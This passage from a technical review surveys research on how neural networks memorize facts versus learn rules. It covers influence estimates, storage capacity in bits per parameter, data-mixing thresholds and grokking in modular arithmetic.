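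About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is small, but many of the memorized images were outliers or mislabeled, and removing those might have been expected to improve accuracy.

The influence estimates are stronger evidence. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which memorizing a training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 test images, almost 9% of the test set, and 774 of these depended on a single training image. When they retrained the network without the influential training images, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, nearly all of it because of those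 test images. Memorizing an image thus helped almost exclusively with a few closely related images, as the theory predicts.

Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which reflect flaws in how the collection was assembled. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these were similar but separate photographs. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, Feldman and Zhang found only 35 influential pairs.

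How much memorization helps therefore depends on the data. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, notes that in later proofs, too, learners must memorize singletons, but that it is unclear how far these proofs apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorizing rare examples can also help models handle new combinations of those examples' features.

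### The Rules-and-Facts model

In Feldman's theory, memorization is useful because it helps with new cases. Farné and colleagues instead treat recalling the exceptions as a goal in itself, just as an English speaker needs to know "went" as well as "jumped". Their Rules-and-Facts model is simple enough to solve mathematically when the numbers of examples and input features are both very large.

Each input x is a list of d random numbers. A hidden list of weights w*, called the teacher, defines the rule:

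y = sign(w* · x)

The teacher's label is +1 if the weighted sum of the inputs is positive and −1 if it is negative. Most training examples carry this label, but a fraction ε of them are facts, whose labels are chosen by coin flip. The learner is given the inputs and labels, but not the teacher's weights or any indication of which examples are facts.

Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The generalization error is the share of new inputs for which the network's label differs from the teacher's. The memorization error is the share of facts in the training data that the network labels incorrectly. A network that had learned the rule perfectly but memorized none of the facts would have a generalization error of zero and a memorization error of 50%, because the facts' labels are random and match the rule half the time.

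The learner cannot distinguish the facts from label noise. If 20% of the examples are facts, half of those contradict the rule, so the data look as if someone had flipped each label with 10% probability. But the evaluator has recorded which examples are facts and tests the network on them. A network that ignores labels that contradict the rule will do well on the usual test with new inputs but fail the test on the facts.

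A linear network, with one weight per input feature, cannot both recall the facts and learn the rule well. Farné and colleagues consider a case with 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per feature, where no method can get the generalization error below 20.1%. The best linear network reaches 20.8%, but only with regularization strong enough to make it forget many of the facts. With weaker regularization, it recalls more facts but learns the rule less well. No setting makes both errors reasonably low.

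Extra parameters reduce this conflict. Farné and colleagues passed the inputs through a layer of fixed random units and trained only the weights out of that layer. As they widened the layer, the network could lower both errors at once, and when the layer was wide enough, it could recall every fact.

In the limit of infinite width, such a network becomes a form of kernel regression. Its prediction for an input is a weighted sum over all the training examples, in which a function called the kernel, K(ρ), measures how similar the input is to each example. The overlap ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the two errors, only two properties of the kernel matter, and a simple kernel shows both:

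K(ρ) = a · ρ + b · ρ²

The first term can represent the teacher's linear rule, and the second stores facts. Two unrelated inputs with 10,000 features typically have an overlap ρ of about 0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. When a training input is repeated, ρ² is 1. The second term therefore hardly affects predictions for new inputs, but it can correct the answer for a training input, much as a lookup table would.

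Regularization determines how much use the network makes of that storage. When training minimizes the squared error, the regularization strength that gives the lowest generalization error is

λ = a · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b

or practically zero if this is negative. The storage term b reduces the amount of regularization needed because it absorbs odd labels that would otherwise distort the linear part.

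If b is too small, the network needs a positive λ to learn the rule as well as possible, which reduces its recall of the facts. If b is too large, the network recalls every fact but learns the rule less well than it could. At an intermediate value of b, λ is practically zero, and the network recalls every fact while reaching the lowest generalization error that any of these kernels can achieve with this loss. The share of storage needed to reach this point grows with the fraction of facts: b is 0.94 times a when 10% of the examples are facts, and 1.45 times a when 20% are.

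The ratio b/a is about 0.36 for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and about 0.09 for networks with units based on the smooth error function. When facts made up 10% of the data, the ReLU kernel could fit them almost perfectly and still generalize well, while the error-function kernel could not do both.

Training data have a different effect from parameters. More examples per feature reduce the generalization error, and the kernel method can still recall every fact, however many facts there are. But with the squared-error loss, quadrupling the data only halves the generalization error, whereas the best possible method would cut it to a quarter. With another common loss, a linear network matches the faster rate when there are no facts, but numerical results suggest that even a small share of facts makes the error fall more slowly.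 Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and also memorize the facts.

They also tried the task on CIFAR-10. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were photographs of cars labeled +1 or −1 at random. With fixed kernels, the two goals still conflicted. They then trained networks on 6,144 images, including 1,228 cars, froze everything except the final layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization to test whether the learned features allowed a network to do both tasks at once.

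With random features, the final layer that was best at telling new cats from dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. Features learned by a two-layer network improved both scores, but some conflict between the two tasks remained. With features from a four-layer network that had a similar number of parameters, the final layer that was best on cats and dogs also got every car label right. Learning the features, and not just having many of them, made a large difference. Farné and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show that depth caused the improvement.

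The CIFAR-10 task is also easier than the theoretical one because all its facts are cars, so a network can learn to handle cars separately from cats and dogs. In the theoretical task, nothing about an input shows whether it is a fact.

### From small networks to language models

The four-layer network disproves the claim that a network can learn a rule only by recalling exceptions less well. Small or idealized settings also let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the share of facts. But results from these settings are a poor basis for predicting how many errors a particular language model will make. An infinitely wide network has unlimited capacity, so researchers cannot use one to measure how many facts a network of a given size can hold. The facts in the Rules-and-Facts model are also single yes-or-no labels, and the evaluator tests them with the same inputs used in training.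 A person asking a language model about a fact will usually word the question differently from the training text.

Some evidence suggests that this general picture also holds for language models. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* cites controlled studies in which language models generalized well after memorizing noisy data, and larger models memorized more without overfitting. It also describes how models often give the original answer to a familiar brainteaser after researchers have changed it to make the answer easy. The essay suggests that this error may do little harm to answers on unrelated problems, as in benign overfitting.

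In the brainteaser case, a model uses a memorized answer where it should reason. A model can also make the opposite error and apply a rule where none holds. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied this error in five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Suppose a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and then that Raul lives in Paris. It may infer that Raul speaks French, which is reasonable. But if the others live in Paris and code in Java, it may also infer that Raul codes in Java.

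Huang and colleagues trained the models further on invented people. Each person had one of five facts, such as a city, and each fact came with one of five attributes, such as a language. The training data included everyone's fact but only 20% of people's attributes, and the models had to predict the attributes of the rest. One set of pairs matched cities with their real languages, and another matched them with wrong ones. The other three sets were arbitrary.

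The scores below are the average position of the answer that fits the training pattern when the model ranks all ten candidates. A score of 0 means that this answer always came first. A model that had learned only which five candidates were of the right type, and guessed among those, would score 2 on average.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and color | Sport and music |
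|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models did almost perfectly on the real languages, probably because they already knew which language people speak in each city. On the invented pairings, 17 of the 20 scores are below 2, so the models usually picked up the false rule to some extent. But Qwen-2 did not learn two of the pairings at all, and several other scores are only slightly better than guessing.

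Models learned an association from as few as four people per pairing with both facts. The association had no exceptions in the invented data, so a learner could not have discovered from those examples alone that it was spurious. Whether the inference counts as generalization or hallucination depends on whether the association holds in the real world. This kind of error differs from guessing a stranger's birthday, because the data contain a pattern that points to one particular wrong answer.

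To find out why models generalize so readily, Huang and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. In a standard transformer, two matrices, called the value and output matrices, together determine what the layer passes on. Theorists often multiply them into one matrix to simplify the mathematics, since this doesn't change what the network can represent. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on facts about 80 people, with both facts included for only 20 of them. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices could infer the missing facts for the other 60.

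Training favors a different solution in each version. With separate matrices, gradually adjusting the parameters favors a combined matrix with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). Such a matrix tends to be built from a few shared patterns, so what the network learns about one resident of Paris carries over to others. With a single matrix, training favors a small sum of squared entries, which leaves at zero any entry that the training data do not require, including those that would link Raul to Java.

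Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the version with separate matrices prefers the answer that fits the pattern by a margin of at least

min(√(people with both facts / people with only the first), 1)

For 20 and 60 people, this is about 0.58. The margin is positive once each pairing has one person with both facts, which fits the few examples the large models needed. For the single matrix, the margin over the other possible answers is exactly zero. The proof assumes a simplified layer that always attends equally to the person and the question, so it offers a possible explanation for the five language models' behavior but does not establish that they work the same way.

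## Measuring how many facts a network can store

Nobody can count the facts in ordinary training text, so researchers measuring storage usually generate facts at random, train a network on them and work out how many bits it has learned. Dividing that by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter, which can be compared across networks of different sizes.

Simple counting sets an upper limit on this figure. If each of W parameters takes b bits, the network has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If there are K questions with V possible answers each, there are V^K possible sets of facts. A type of network that can store any of these sets needs at least one setting for each. Therefore, as *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) sets out,

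b · W ≥ K · log₂ V

A network with 16-bit parameters can't store more than 16 bits of random facts per parameter. Trained networks fall well short of this limit.

### From loss to bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated profiles of up to 20 million fictional people. Each profile lists a name, a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program picks all of these independently at random, except that the employer determines the city of work. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. Together with gender, these give about 2^47.6 combinations, so each profile contains about 47.6 bits besides the name.

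The program then writes a short biography, choosing among 50 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffling the sentences. It writes a new version every time, so the model trains on the same facts repeatedly but rarely on the same text. Each appearance of a fact is called an exposure.

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss in bits is log₂(1/p). A model that knows nothing about a person's birth date has to spread its probability evenly over 67,200 dates, for a loss of about 16 bits. If it later gives the correct date a probability of one quarter, the loss is down to 2 bits and the model has learned 14. Only the words that state a fact count, not stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance". Names count too, because the program picks them from 160 million combinations. For N people,

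bits stored = N · (log₂ 160,000,000 − name loss) + N · (47.6 − attribute loss)

where both losses are averages per person, in bits. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, the parameters must on average hold at least this much information.

They trained models of the GPT-2 design, an early OpenAI language model, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The number of attributes, the length of the answers and the number of layers made little difference, as long as there were at least two layers. Models large enough to need only 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly all the facts. After some further training on questions about other people, the models also answered questions about most of these facts.

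At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They put the combined text at 20.5 billion words, so their estimate assumes, without measuring it, that the text contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

In a partial replication, *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small transformers on questions about invented people and measured a somewhat lower capacity, about 1.6 bits per parameter. Their earlier runs, which used fewer kinds of facts and different training settings, had reached 2 bits per parameter.

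### Exposures, precision and junk data

With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li's best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Differences between designs also appeared. A transformer without its feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts, held as much as a complete one after 1,000 exposures but less than two thirds as much after 100. Design therefore seems to affect how quickly a network stores facts more than how many it can eventually hold.

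Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on how much the model stored, so a model can use a quarter of each parameter's 8 bits to store facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced storage to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded only after training, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may also need to be trained at low precision.

A mixture of experts contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. In a version with 32 experts per layer, 8.8% of the parameters were active at a time. Storage per parameter, counting all parameters, was still only 1.3 times lower than in a network without experts when each fact was seen 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 times lower when each was seen 100 times. The number of facts a network can store thus depends mainly on its total number of parameters, not on how many are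 active at a time.

The rest of the training data had a much larger effect. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the data with junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared more than once. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the models stored only a twentieth as much of that information as models trained without junk. Raising the exposures to 1,000 closed most of this gap, though models trained without junk still stored 1.3 times as much after only 100. When the junk instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, it did not reduce storage.

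Adding the same special marker to the start of every useful biography, without any explanation of what the marker meant, reduced the loss of storage capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Putting a site's name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each of its pages might work the same way.

### Separating memorization from generalization

Every attribute in an invented biography is an arbitrary fact. Real text mixes such facts with patterns, so a model can predict a sentence well without having memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures only what a model has memorized by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of such texts.

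The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to encode it. Morris and colleagues therefore define

unintended memorization = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

In practice, they encode each text with whichever of the two models gives it the higher probability. If the reference model needs 50 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs 30, the trained model has memorized 20 bits about the sentence. If the trained model needs 60 bits, it has memorized nothing about the sentence.

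To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues ruled out generalization by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A string therefore contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and other strings don't help to predict it. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and the datasets varied in size. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount each model stored levelled off at a maximum roughly proportional to its number of parameters.

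That maximum was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Averaged across models, it was 3.51 with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision raised it by less than 10%. The total was lower for the two largest datasets, but Morris and colleagues expected it would have kept rising with more training. They describe all their figures as lower bounds on capacity, because training is not guaranteed to find the best parameters.

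They then repeated the experiment on web text with duplicates removed. Unintended memorization again rose with dataset size, but this time it later fell. Loss on held-out text got worse as the data approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a model without room for every text has to share information between texts, which leads it to learn general patterns. They call this turning point the start of grokking, a term for a delayed jump in accuracy on new cases.

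Another test supports this reading. Models trained on very small datasets could always complete a training text from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on large datasets completed training texts almost exactly as often as texts they had never seen, so their successes came from generalization.

On real text, however, this measure doesn't count all the facts a model has stored. The strongest reference model had trained on much more data than the models it was compared with, and it would have stored many common facts, such as the capitals of countries. If a smaller model has also stored one of these facts, the measure leaves it out, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's method would count every bit of it.

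### Real company records

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on real facts, such as founding dates, legal representatives and registration numbers, from a table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still learn at least 95% of them. For a fixed amount of training, capacity grew linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters predicted the capacity of a model eight times as large. The parameter counts exclude embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token.

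With model size held constant, capacity rose with the number of passes through the data, called epochs, and levelled off at about 1,000:

capacity = C* − a · e^(−b · epochs)

Here C* is the eventual maximum, and a and b are constants. To check the formula, Lu and colleagues gave a model 10% more facts than its estimated C*, and it failed to learn them all even after 3,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the models could hardly reach the 95% standard.

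They also trained models on facts from Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion entries of this kind. By extending the line to a model about 3,000 times larger than any they trained, they estimated that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata in 100 epochs. Longer training should lower the number of parameters needed, because 100 epochs is well short of saturation.

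The estimate comes to about 67 parameters per fact. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 1 bit per parameter for 100 exposures, those parameters could store 67 bits. Choosing one item out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, so the two results agree to within a small factor, even though Lu and colleagues counted facts rather than bits. Counting bits would have been difficult because real facts are partly predictable. For example, a model can often guess a company's longitude if the company's name includes its region.

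### Storing the same fact more than once

Lu and colleagues found that models saved capacity on only some of the facts that could be derived from others. In principle, a model that stores two companies' longitudes and can subtract does not need to store the difference between them. But the models learned these differences about as poorly when the training data included the longitudes of the same companies as when it included those of other companies. They also saved no capacity when they had to learn both a company's registration number and which company has a given number. They did save capacity when two attributes of the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that type.

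Johnston and colleagues found a likely reason for part of this waste. They studied questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The amount their models stored best fit the assumption that each fact was stored twice. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. Once it has found Bob's mother in an earlier layer, it can't go back to look up her boss, so it needs a second copy of that fact in a later layer. Models that first wrote out the name of Bob's mother seemed to need only one copy of each fact.

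The training procedure also affects the measured capacity. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of invented facts perfectly. They tuned many training settings, including the schedule for reducing the learning rate (the size of the training steps). With 360 or more facts, sets in which some facts followed from others needed smaller networks than sets of unrelated facts. This advantage disappeared when they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, as earlier studies had done. Some of the waste that Lu and colleagues observed may therefore come from how they trained their models, although Basareh and colleagues used much smaller networks and datasets.

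### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the network had to learn | Amount of training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in varied biographies | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in varied biographies | 100 exposures | 1 |
| Johnston and colleagues | answers about invented people | until the loss stopped falling | 1.6 |
| Morris and colleagues | every token of random strings | 1 million steps | 3.5 to 3.6 |
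| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, all of them correctly | up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0 to 2.2 |

Song and Ye (2026) measured an even lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* Their transformers had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and learned one random label for each random input. They regularized the models heavily, with dropout and a strong penalty on large weights. They chose these settings to match their arithmetic experiments rather than to maximize storage, and they note that their maxima are not upper bounds.

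Repetition explains the difference between 1 and 2 bits, but probably not the one between 2 and 3.6. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li and still measured only 2.0 to 2.2 bits in their larger datasets. But they required every fact to be correct, whereas Morris and colleagues gave partial credit and used whichever dataset size produced the highest total. Memorizing random strings is also simpler than learning from biographies, where a model has to recognize the same fact in many wordings and only the fact counts toward the total. These experiments differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributes.

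Counting different parameters can completely change the result. Basareh and colleagues, who exclude embeddings from their count, report that the number of facts grows exponentially with a transformer's width. This seems to contradict the linear growth in the other studies. In their largest dataset, 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, but the network has only 4,617 parameters outside the embeddings. Storing all the facts in those parameters would require about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the embeddings. The embeddings made up 99% of all parameters and grew in proportion to the number of facts. When all parameters are counted, storage in the larger datasets stays close to 2 bits per parameter.

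Each of these figures is the most that a particular type of network stored under a particular training procedure, and better training could raise it. The only proven limit is still the number of bits in the parameters. Li cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the theoretical link between a commercial model's size and how much knowledge it stores.

### How many parameters a million birthdays need

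A million birthdays contain about 8.5 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a network would need about 4.3 million parameters to store them, and at 3.6 bits about 2.4 million.

This assumes that the network only has to produce a date for each name on the list. If it also has to store which names are on the list, picking a million names out of Allen-Zhu and Li's 160 million takes at least another 7.3 bits per person. The total is then 15.8 million bits, which requires 7.9 million parameters at 2 bits each or 4.4 million at 3.6. If each birthday appears only 100 times in training, the network stores about 1 bit per parameter and needs about 16 million parameters.

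A practical model needs far more than this, because it must also store grammar, general patterns and many other facts. Guo and Li argue that the capacity available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters suggests, because regularization limits memorization and structured knowledge takes up much of the space. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, models that also learned to classify product reviews memorized fewer facts about companies.

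### Facts that are not worth storing

A model may also learn none of the birthdays, even if it has room for all of them. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. When biographies made up 30% or less of the training data, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people. At 40%, it got 80% of the facts right. With the mixture held constant, models below a certain size learned almost no biographies, while larger models learned most of them.

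Longer training did not remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training mixture, a model with 70 million parameters saw each one about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 1,000 exposures were enough even when seven eighths of the training data was junk, probably because the junk consisted of random facts that appeared too rarely for the model to learn. Web text, by contrast, contains patterns that a model can always learn better, so it competes with the biographies for capacity.

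Gu and colleagues compare this competition to packing a knapsack. Training minimizes the total loss, so an ideal learner uses each bit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with the capacity M spent on it according to a power law:

loss = C + A · M^(−α)

One more bit spent on web text then reduces the loss by αA · M^(−α−1). One more bit spent on a fact reduces it by roughly f, the frequency of that fact in the training data. The fact is worth storing only if

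f > αA · M^(−α−1)

As a model grows, it gains less from using another bit of capacity for web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency. From the loss on web text, they predicted that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a biography would fall in proportion to M^(−1.28), where M is the number of parameters. The measured exponent was −1.15, which means that doubling the number of parameters lets a model learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer.

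A similar threshold applies to rules. Gu and colleagues also added examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points to the training data. Accuracy on new examples again stayed low until the model was large enough or the examples were common enough. A model might not learn a rule that rarely helps predict the training text, even if the rule takes few bits to store.

If frequency decides which facts a model stores, removing some facts from the training data can increase the number it learns. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people from one data mixture. When Gu and colleagues discarded 44% of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, the model learned about 40% of the original facts. When they discarded only 37.5%, each biography was still too rare, and accuracy was almost zero. Adding short summaries to real Wikipedia biographies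 also raised the frequency of each fact without increasing the share of biographies in the data. In the best case, this multiplied the number of facts learned by 20.

Uneven repetition can also help by shortening a plateau in learning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that models first learn general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Their performance then plateaus before they begin to learn about individual people. The plateau is almost proportional in length to the number of people, and it is shorter if some people appear more often than others. But if the imbalance is too great, models learn the facts about rarer people poorly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally kept the plateau short and increased the knowledge stored by the end.

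The order of the data also matters, because new facts can overwrite old ones. Lu and colleagues found that a model trained only on book authors learned 76% of them, but retained none after later training on the longitudes of companies. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on biographies of one group of people and then another. Its knowledge of the first group collapsed within a few hundred steps of the switch, before it had learned much about the second. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new data restored part of the lost knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

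## Grokking: when a network replaces a stored table with a rule

A network with room to store all its training examples may still learn the rule behind them. Researchers have studied this mostly in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 = 37 because 150 − 113 = 37.

The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits, but a one-line program can print it. A network can get its training examples right either by storing the answers or by learning to add. Its accuracy on entries left out of training shows which it has done.

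### The first observation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so a network could not use digits and had to learn from the table alone how the symbols relate.

In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 training steps, it answered nearly all of these examples correctly. On the examples in the other half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Someone who stopped the run after 50,000 steps could have concluded that the network could only memorize.

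The delay grew quickly as the network saw less of the table. When the task was to combine permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30% of the table needed 40 to 50% more steps for each percentage point of data that Power and colleagues removed. With much larger shares of the table, accuracy on new examples rose almost together with training accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most of the other techniques the team tried.

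### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, then analyzed its weights to work out how it adds. The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations.

A dial with 113 evenly spaced marks shows why this works. Turning the pointer from 0 by 100 marks and then by another 50 leaves it at 37, because the count starts again after each full turn. The network uses several such dials, which turn at different speeds. On a dial with frequency k, the number a turns the pointer by k · a marks, or an angle of w · a, where w = 2πk/113.

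The network first looks up the position of each number on the dial, in the form of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These values are part of the embeddings. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine them to find the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights turn the dial back by each possible answer c and give that answer the score

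cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer, because the pointer is then back at zero, and less than 1 otherwise.

A single dial would score some wrong answers almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one mark short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

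Evidence from inside the network supports the claim that it uses a rule, which correct answers alone can't show, as the past-tense debate made clear. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, and removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70%.

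Nanda and colleagues then tracked how the rule developed during training. They measured the loss on all pairs using only the five frequencies, which shows how well the rule works on its own. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, which shows how much the network still relies on stored answers. Stored answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five frequencies should do them little harm.

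| Epochs | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The rule therefore developed gradually over thousands of epochs in which the usual test showed no progress. The network still got new pairs wrong because the stored answers interfered with the rule. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the rest of the table. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process in two-layer networks, where weight decay prunes the frequencies that the final solution doesn't use.

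Networks can learn modular addition in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied how the weights were updated. All their networks fitted the training pairs, but only some went on to generalize, and those all used rotations.

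However, how much of the network the rule occupied varied widely with the training method. With standard training on addition modulo 31, the rule used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues equalized the size of the learning signal that each neuron received, the rule used about 254. The network with the more compact rule later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using idle neurons, while the network with the more spread-out rule held up better when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

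### Why the rule wins

Once a network fits its training data, it might seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay provides one. With weight decay, training minimizes

prediction loss + (α/2) · (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A network can reduce its prediction loss further by giving the right answers higher scores, but this takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore favors whichever way of answering produces high scores from small weights. Varma and colleagues call the parts of a network that carry out one such way of answering a circuit, and they call a circuit efficient if it needs little weight for a given score.

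A circuit that stores answers needs more weight for each new training example, while a circuit that performs addition needs no more weight for 10,000 examples than for 1,000. Storing the answers should therefore need less weight than the rule for very small datasets, and more above some critical size. For grokking to occur, the network must also learn the rule more slowly than it memorizes. Otherwise, accuracy on new examples rises from the start of training.

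Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 by measuring how large a network's weights had to be to reach a given score. For memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. For the rule, they trained networks on large parts of the addition table and checked that nearly all of each network's output came from rotations. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the weights needed by the networks using the rule did not depend on the dataset's size.

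The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned, an effect Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until the networks answered everything correctly, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the rest fell to nearly zero, even though the training data contained nothing new, unlike in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments on forgetting, where new biographies displaced old ones. Ungrokking also occurred at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay. This fits the theory, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient.

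Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues call the result semi-grokking, a delayed rise to partial accuracy. To look for it, they trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12 to 16% of the table. At least six ended with partial accuracy, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. The theory allows for semi-grokking but doesn't require it, so ungrokking is a stronger test of the theory.

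The critical size depends, however, on whether the network has already learned the rule. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% accuracy on new pairs. Networks that had already learned the rule fell to about 70% only when Varma and colleagues cut the training data to between 800 and 1,000 pairs. For this reason, they call the idea of a critical size "oversimplified".

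A more serious difficulty is that the network that took nearly a million steps to learn division was trained without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularization. Varma and colleagues suggest that training without weight decay also favors efficient solutions, but less strongly, which would explain why grokking is then slower and harder to produce. But they did not test this, and they consider their account incomplete.

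### The effects of data and model size

Two studies from 2026 measured how long networks take to learn the rule. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 configurations combined three widths with four settings each for the share of the table used in training, the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% accuracy on new pairs within 150,000 steps. In those runs, the number of steps roughly followed

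steps ∝ width^(−0.27) · data^(−2.04) · (learning rate)^(−0.50) · (weight decay)^(−0.64)

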